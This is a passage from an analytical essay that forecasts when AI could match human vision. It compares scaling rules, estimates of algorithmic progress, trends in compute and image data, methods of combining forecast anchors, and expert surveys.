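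After 115 training runs, they found that the hidden layers inside each block should grow fastest with compute, then the number of layers, and then the width, which is how many numbers represent each patch. Taken together, ten times the compute calls for about 2.5 times the parameters, which leaves enough for about four times as many images. This agrees well with the other published rules for image classifiers:

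| Rule | Network | Parameters, for 10 times the compute | Images, for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Convolutional | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Transformer | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Smith and colleagues | Convolutional | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their rule by designing SoViT-400m to use the same training compute as ViT-g. SoViT-400m has 428 million parameters and processed 40 billion images. ViT-g has 1,011 million and processed 16 billion. Their ImageNet accuracies are 90.3% and 90.2%. The stated compute of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP covers only the forward pass. With the backward pass, it is

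6 × (4.28 × 10⁸) × 256 × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

A network's best proportions depend on the task. SoViT-400m scored 43.7 at labelling every region of a picture, behind ViT-g's 44.8 and barely ahead of a smaller transformer's 43.5. Naming objects is only part of seeing, so an estimate based on a network that suits ImageNet could be too low for other visual tasks.

Orhan's 2021 estimates of the video needed were much higher than his 2023 estimate, partly because he had extrapolated from one factor alone instead of increasing video, parameters and pixels together, as he did in 2023.

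### How quickly has the compute requirement fallen?

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was that the compute needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) splits that saving into the part from fewer passes over the training set and the part from less compute per pass.

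| Network | Fewer passes | Less compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11-fold | 0.38 (an increase) | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 22-fold | 2-fold | 44-fold |

EfficientNet-B0 reached the target after 4 passes through the training data instead of 90. Hernandez and Brown call needing fewer passes "data efficiency", but every network trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, so the result does not show that a smaller dataset would have been enough.

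The figure of 44 depends on some details of the experiment. AlexNet came within half a point of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule that controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters, which often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Part of the progress came from using a network of a suitable size, since shrinking ResNet-50 to suit this easy target cut its compute by about half. Only AlexNet had been tuned for this level of accuracy, though, so the newer networks could probably have reached it with even less compute. Hernandez and Brown think they underestimated progress overall, because their method doesn't count inventions that first made an accuracy possible.

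Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining old networks. Their dataset covers 124 ImageNet models, and they fitted roughly this formula:

accuracy = S(compute, year) × S(data, year)

S is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Because the two curves are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Including the year shows how much more a given amount of compute or data achieved in later models. In the fit, each year improved accuracy about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. Resampling the models to allow for chance gave an estimate that compute requirements halve every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

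Epoch AI expresses this result as 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 (1.75-fold to 6-fold). Hernandez and Brown's rate of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year falls just below that interval, but within the interval of 0.21 to 0.65 that Epoch AI used until October 2023.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms reduced the data needed by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year, with an interval that includes no progress at all. Improvements that reduced the compute needed explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the gain in accuracy as those that reduced the data needed. The estimate for data is weaker than the one for compute because their dataset was too small to separate the effect of data reliably without extra assumptions. Still, it does not support a forecast that better algorithms will rapidly reduce the number of photographs needed.

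"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" attributes 42% of the improvement between AlexNet and ViT-e, a transformer with 4 billion parameters, to better algorithms, 44% to more compute and 15% to more data. Each share depends on which change one makes first, so the paper averages over every possible order.

The rate also depends on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% halves every 0.67 months. The second rate, equivalent to a 240,000-fold reduction every year, mostly reflects that early designs could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown found less difference between targets, with the requirement halving every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at ResNet-50's, but both targets were easy to reach by 2019.

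Thompson and colleagues' finding that three years of better algorithms were worth ten times the compute gives another estimate, between the other two:

| Estimate | Evidence | Saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Retrained networks | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | Published results | 2.2-fold | 11 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Published results | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

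Two of the transformers that Smith and colleagues compared allow a rough check on later progress. SoViT-400m (May 2023) came within 0.2 points of ViT-G (June 2021) on ImageNet and matched it on ImageNetV2, using less than half the chip time. This implies that the chip time fell about 1.5-fold a year, more slowly than in any of the three estimates. But this is only one pair of models, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues were trying to match a given budget, not to find the least compute needed for that accuracy.

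### Flips, crops and hidden patches

Augmentation means altering training images in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. AlexNet's developers mirrored photographs and cropped them at random, and both techniques became standard. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) reports that all known competitive vision models use augmentation.

Each alteration to a training image assumes that the correct label stays the same. This is true when a photograph of a cat is mirrored, but not when a "b" is mirrored into a "d". Recolouring teaches a network to ignore the lighting in a room, but also the colour difference between ripe and unripe tomatoes. If the assumption is right, the network can learn the same fact from fewer photographs, but otherwise the alteration removes information it needed.

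*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a program to search for the best combination of shifts, rotations and other changes to training photographs. The resulting combination raised the record accuracy on ImageNet from 83.1% to 83.5%. The same gain would take only about 8% more photographs, according to Hestness and colleagues' learning curve. The combination also worked well on other collections, including flowers, cars and aircraft, which suggests that its assumptions hold for many kinds of photograph. Augmentation as a whole must be worth far more than 8%, but most learning curves already include it, so adding its benefit to a forecast would count it twice.

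Self-supervised methods rely on similar assumptions, because without labels the training task has to indicate what matters in an image:

| Method | Training task | What has to be true of the images |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, MoCo-v2 | Match two altered versions of one picture and tell them apart from other pictures | The alterations don't matter, and other pictures show other things |
| DINO | Match the outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of a picture | A part and the whole show the same thing, in any colours |
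| Temporal classification | Tell which few minutes of video a frame comes from | What stays the same for minutes is worth recognising |
| Masked autoencoder | Fill in hidden patches | The visible parts largely determine the hidden ones |
| Aw and colleagues' video model | Predict a later frame from an earlier one and a few patches | Appearances persist, and most change is movement |

The masked autoencoder relies on the weakest assumption, so Orhan's had to learn from video alone some of the robustness that his temporal classifier got from artificial blur and colour changes.

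### Did evolution supply the missing data?

CLIP learned from a few hundred times as many images as a four-year-old has seen, if repeated images are counted the same way for both. This may be because people inherit much of what they need for seeing, or because a child learns with a much larger network from richer data, including moving scenes, touch and objects the child chose to pick up.

In the results of Zhai and colleagues, a network with 303 million parameters needed 20 to 100 times fewer images than one with 5.5 million. Orhan estimates that the brain uses about 330,000 times as many synapses for vision as the larger network has parameters. If that difference in size brought even a small part of the same benefit, it would account for the child's advantage.

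But those models were trained on up to 3 billion different images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, their large transformer did worse than the smaller one. Model size alone therefore doesn't fully explain how a child learns so much from the same few rooms.

Evolution can't have passed on a fully wired visual system, because the genome is too small to describe one. This limits how much can be explained by a common version of the inheritance argument, which treats evolution as a long period of training whose results reach the child through the genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, or 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the whole body. Listing the connections of 10¹⁴ synapses, at about 30 bits to identify each target neuron, would take 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 500,000 genomes.

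This doesn't rule out inheriting a small trained recogniser. At 16 bits per parameter, the smallest transformer of Zhai and colleagues would take up 11 megabytes, about 1.5% of the genome. But evolution is a poor way to train one, because natural selection depends on which animals survived and reproduced, and most of what they saw didn't affect that. Evolution also couldn't have prepared anyone for recent inventions such as clocks, which the youngest children in Huber and colleagues' tests often failed to recognise.

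The better reply to the genome argument is that a strong bias can be very short. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a first layer with 64 outputs at each position. If every output depends on every input, the layer needs

(224 × 224 × 3) × (224 × 224 × 64) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹ parameters

A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each three pixels wide, needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 parameters for a colour image. That is one for every 280 million in the equivalent fully connected layer, because the convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels and uses the same filters across the whole image. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* traces the local computation in these networks to biological vision. Brains have no obvious way to copy a filter from one place to another, so if they reuse filters at all, they must do it differently.

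In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiment, this bias helped at 9 million photographs but had become a handicap by 90 million. Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has seen between 10.6 and 85 million images, almost exactly the range in which the advantage disappears. Explaining children's whole advantage would therefore require other or stronger biases, and the genome has room for many rules of this length.

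The dispute matters for forecasts because the two explanations imply different compute requirements. If short inherited rules make children efficient, researchers who discover equivalent rules could train a machine on a childhood's worth of data with little extra compute. If brain size is responsible, a machine could also learn from that much data, but it would need a far larger network and the compute to run it on every frame.

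## How does a requirement become a date?

At recent rates of growth, a model that needs 1,000 times as much compute as the largest so far is about three years away. Uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve moves that date by a little over a year, while a thousandfold error in the requirement moves it by three years. The largest image datasets were growing more slowly, at about 22% a year in 2022, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 34 years.

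### The dating formula

years = log(requirement ÷ largest run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still missing, and the denominator is the number gained each year. The gain in efficiency is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times the compute of the largest training run, compute grows fourfold a year, and efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year and meets the requirement in three years. The 2.5-fold rate is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image classifiers. The table keeps compute growth at fourfold a year and varies the requirement and the efficiency rate, with the efficiency rates taken from the ends of that estimate's 80% interval.

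| Yearly gain in efficiency | Requirement equals largest run | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75-fold | 0 years | 3.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 2.5-fold | 0 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 6-fold | 0 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |

The date changes by 1.3 years down the table's middle column, where only algorithmic progress varies, and by six years across the middle row, where only the compute requirement varies. Estimates of the compute for human vision run from 10²² to 10²⁹ FLOP, a wider range than the table covers, so better measurements of algorithmic progress would do little to narrow the range of dates.

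The requirement also has to assume the algorithms of the year the count starts from. The Bio Anchors figures assume 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster who compares them with a 2025 training run first has to adjust them for five years of algorithmic progress. Without that adjustment, the forecast date is two years too late.

### How long can compute grow fivefold a year?

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of industry figures. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. At fivefold growth, the thousandfold gap would close 2.7 years after the starting run. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so the gap would close in early 2028.

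Errors in estimating the compute of a single training run barely change the forecast date. Epoch AI lists Grok-3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the estimate based on xAI's cluster was 4.6 × 10²⁶. That difference shifts the date by about six weeks.

The growth rate is a bigger worry because most of it comes from spending. According to the dashboard, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured rate. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving, closing the thousandfold gap would take 5.2 years instead of 2.7.

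Growth in spending will have to slow at some point. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, one run would cost $1 trillion by about 2031. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the industry's yearly capital spending on AI was only approaching that amount. The leading laboratories can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they have most of the chips, their growth will depend on chip production, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, closing the thousandfold gap would take 3.8 years.

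The formula is therefore reasonable for a gap of a few orders of magnitude. It probably gives too early a date for a millionfold gap, because the trend in spending would have to continue almost until a single training run cost as much as the industry now spends in a year.

### Does the growth of language models carry over to vision?

Epoch AI's list of notable models labels each one by field, so vision can be tracked separately. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, and ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer, used 1.9 × 10²³ in February 2023. Training compute grew 3.5-fold a year between these two models, compared with 4.4-fold for notable models of all kinds since 2010 (a regression on the same page gives 4.7-fold).

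No model on the list after April 2023 is labelled as vision only. Developers still build dedicated vision models, such as Meta's DINOv3, but the largest systems that process images are now multimodal models or video generators.

| Model | What it does | Date | Training compute, FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Transcribes speech | September 2022 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1/120,000 |
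| ViT-22B | Classifies images | February 2023 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1/2,600 |
| Movie Gen Video | Generates video | October 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1/310 |
| Seed1.5-VL | Answers questions about images and video | May 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1/360 |
| Grok 4 | Handles text, images and speech | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

A forecaster must decide which training run counts as the largest so far. Starting from ViT-22B instead of Grok 4 adds 3.1 years to the forecast at current rates, before allowing for slower growth in dedicated vision models. Starting from Grok 4 assumes that all of its compute was useful for vision, although most of it presumably went to text.

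Cost does not explain why vision models are so much smaller. At the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Epoch AI uses for 2023, Movie Gen Video would have cost about $4 million to train. Cannell's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for human vision would cost $2.5 million, which any large laboratory could afford.

Robotics points to a different constraint. Epoch AI found that the largest models for controlling robot hands and arms typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models. Their training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, nearly as fast as the frontier's, so they stay roughly three years behind. The 1% figure overstates robot-specific training, because it includes all the earlier training of any language or vision model built into the robot's controller. In the cases where Epoch AI could separate out robot-specific training, that training used at most about 10²³ FLOP.

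Many of these robot models come from laboratories that train far larger systems, so Epoch AI concludes that the laboratories cannot yet use more compute effectively for robotics, partly because they lack robot data. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) adds that small vision-language models are already good enough for the recognition that robots need. If so, a better frontier model would help robots little. Investment in language models makes more compute available for perception, but perception developers use it only to the extent that it improves results with their data and on their tasks.

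### The slower clock of data

The same formula works for data, using the growth of datasets instead of compute. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues found in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that the largest vision datasets doubled every 41.5 months, which is growth of 22% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap in data takes 34 years to close. It takes 13 years if better algorithms also cut the data requirement by a factor of 1.4 each year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's uncertain estimate.

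Running out of images is a more distant problem. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of images on the internet from a photography market report and uploads to social media, counting one second of usable YouTube video as one image. Their median estimate is 4.4 × 10¹² images, growing 8% a year. The printed interval, 8.11 × 10¹² to 2.3 × 10¹³, does not contain the median. The lower end is probably a misprint for 8.11 × 10¹¹, which would put the median in the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, as expected.

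The largest training set of 2022 had 3 billion images, about 1,450 times fewer than the stock. Villalobos and colleagues projected that datasets would catch up with the stock in about 2046 if past growth continued, or in 2039 if datasets grew as fast as affordable compute allowed. The 2046 date does not follow from their published growth rates. With datasets growing 22% a year and the stock 8%, closing the gap would take about 60 years, or somewhat less if the stock's growth slows as they expect. To catch up by 2046, datasets would have to grow by more than 40% a year. They mention a few recent, unusually large datasets that might signal a faster trend, and their simulation may have given these some weight.

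In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion images, while the trend of 22% growth a year predicts a largest dataset of about 5 billion. The estimated stock of images was only 50 times larger than their dataset. On the 22% trend, datasets would use up the stock in the late 2050s, but at the pace between 2022 and 2025 they would do so by 2028. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but a stock estimate evidently can't give a reliable date when the growth rate is this unstable. Epoch AI has already moved the date by which it expects models to have used all high-quality text from 2024 to 2028.

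Villalobos and colleagues left open how much of the image stock is worth training on, because they did not know how to recognise good image data. If a filter kept a ninth of the stock, the same fraction that DataComp's best filter kept of DataComp's own collection, about 5 × 10¹¹ images would remain, five times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

There are also enough hours of video. Villalobos and colleagues cite an old figure of 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute. At that rate, YouTube receives 16,000 hours, the total time a four-year-old has been awake, in 32 minutes. But very little of that video shows one person's continuous view of the world.

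First-person video from children is much scarcer. SAYCam had about 500 hours in 2020, and BabyView had raised the total to about 1,370 by 2024, which is growth of 29% a year. At that pace, the total would match one four-year-old's waking hours in about 2034. Enough video from adults could be available much sooner. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* reports that many robotics laboratories have been buying more of it over the past year. This is weak evidence of growth, because Wing VC is an investor and gives no number of hours. But a hundred people who each recorded eight hours a day would produce 20,000 hours, the amount in Orhan's 2023 projection, in 25 days.

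That may be good enough for recognising objects, since models trained on children's recordings scored about the same as models trained on adults' recordings in *EgoBabyVLM*. But it would not show what a machine can learn from a single childhood. Recording a whole childhood takes as long as the childhood itself, whatever the budget.

### Putting several anchors into one forecast

A forecaster with several estimates of the requirement, or anchors, usually combines them in a mixture to get one probability for each year. The forecaster gives each anchor a weight and a spread around its central value. The probability that the requirement has been met by a given year is the weighted average of the probabilities under each anchor.

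The table shows the chance that Grok 4's training compute was enough for human-level vision under three estimates of the requirement: Cannell's 10²⁴ FLOP, 2 × 10²⁶ from Bio Anchors after the corrections for image models, and 10²⁹ from Bio Anchors with a horizon of one second. The calculation gives each estimate an invented bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and it leaves out improvements in algorithms.

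| Method of combining | If 1% of the compute went to images | If all of it did |
|---|---|---|
| One averaged curve, treating errors as independent | 2% | 62% |
| Mixture, one-third weight for each estimate | 27% | 54% |
| Mixture, half for Cannell and half for Bio Anchors | 38% | 65% |

The averaged curve is badly overconfident. It combines the three estimates as if they were independent measurements, which shrinks the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.87 orders of magnitude even though the estimates disagree by five orders of magnitude. The last row differs from the one above it because two of the three estimates come from the same formula, so giving each estimate a third of the weight counts Bio Anchors twice.

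Cannell and Bio Anchors both put the human brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they are not independent of each other either. An error in that figure would move every row of the table in the same direction. If Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ is right, Cannell's requirement falls tenfold. The Bio Anchors figures fall 63-fold, because there a smaller brain estimate reduces both the size of the model and the data it needs.

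When n estimates have the same standard deviation σ, and each pair has a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the correlation between estimates is 0.8, averaging three of them reduces an uncertainty of 1.5 orders of magnitude only to 1.40, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.34. A forecaster gains much more from adding one anchor of a different kind than from adding many similar ones.

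*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) shows how easily similar estimates accumulate. It calculates that a model with between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters should be enough to match anything a brain does in a second. It starts from Carlsmith's range for the brain, assumes 10 FLOP per parameter, and roughly doubles the result to allow for efficient training. It takes its starting price for compute from Cotra. The rest of the reasoning is original, but the evidence about the brain is mostly Carlsmith's.

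Learning curves are more independent because they don't use an estimate of the brain, but curves based on the same test share its flaws. For example, ImageNet's bad labels distorted the forecasts by Hestness and colleagues and by Thompson and colleagues.

A machine needs both enough compute and enough data, so the forecast is the later of the two dates. If the compute arrives in 2028 and the data in 2034, averaging them would give 2031, when the machine still could not be trained. Mixtures are suited to combining rival estimates of the same quantity. If either of two designs would work, the forecast is the earlier of their dates.

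Epoch AI combines uncertain inputs by simulation, in a forecast of transformative AI. Each run of the simulation draws a requirement, a growth rate for spending, a rate of algorithmic progress and limits on both kinds of growth. The probability for a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement. The results are lopsided, with a 10% chance by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance only by 2084. The long tail comes from runs in which growth reaches its limits before the requirement is met. (Anyone who wants to reproduce the figures should note that the printed specification still centres algorithmic progress on 3.5-fold a year, not on the 2.5-fold rate in the text.)

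Epoch AI also lowered the probability of small compute requirements, because a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. A forecast for vision should make the same kind of adjustment. If the milestone is an adult's score on *BabyVision*, the lowest requirements are less likely because the leading models of January 2026 fell short of that score, but only to the extent that they were held back by compute rather than data or design.

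### What the experts expected

Forecasters can instead ask researchers for a date. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of such surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, in which 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. They expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years, by 2026.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A compute forecast estimates something similar, namely when there will be enough compute to train a model, whether or not anyone trains it.

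The tasks include two perceptual milestones: transcribing accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person, and recognising an object in real scenes after seeing one labelled picture of it. Grace and colleagues name six tasks for which respondents put the even-odds date more than ten years away. These involve mathematics, machine learning research, working out the physics of a virtual world and wiring a house. Neither perceptual task is among them, so respondents gave both at least an even chance of being achieved by 2033.

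Speech recognition had arguably reached the required level before anyone answered the survey, since Whisper nearly matched professional transcribers in 2022, although it still made many errors on harder recordings. The survey kept every task from the 2016 list, whether or not its organisers thought machines could already do it. Recognition from one picture is harder to judge because, although models do well on benchmarks with one or a few labelled examples per category, those tests use selected photographs and seldom include a human score.

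Forecast dates have tended to move earlier. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that the dates for several near-term milestones had moved earlier by a 2019 survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. This is a large shift because a year also passed between the surveys, so the expected wait shrank by two years.

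The wording of a survey question matters even more. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first wording gave a wait of 17 years and the second gave 34 years. In the dating formula, doubling a three-year wait takes a thousandfold increase in the requirement.
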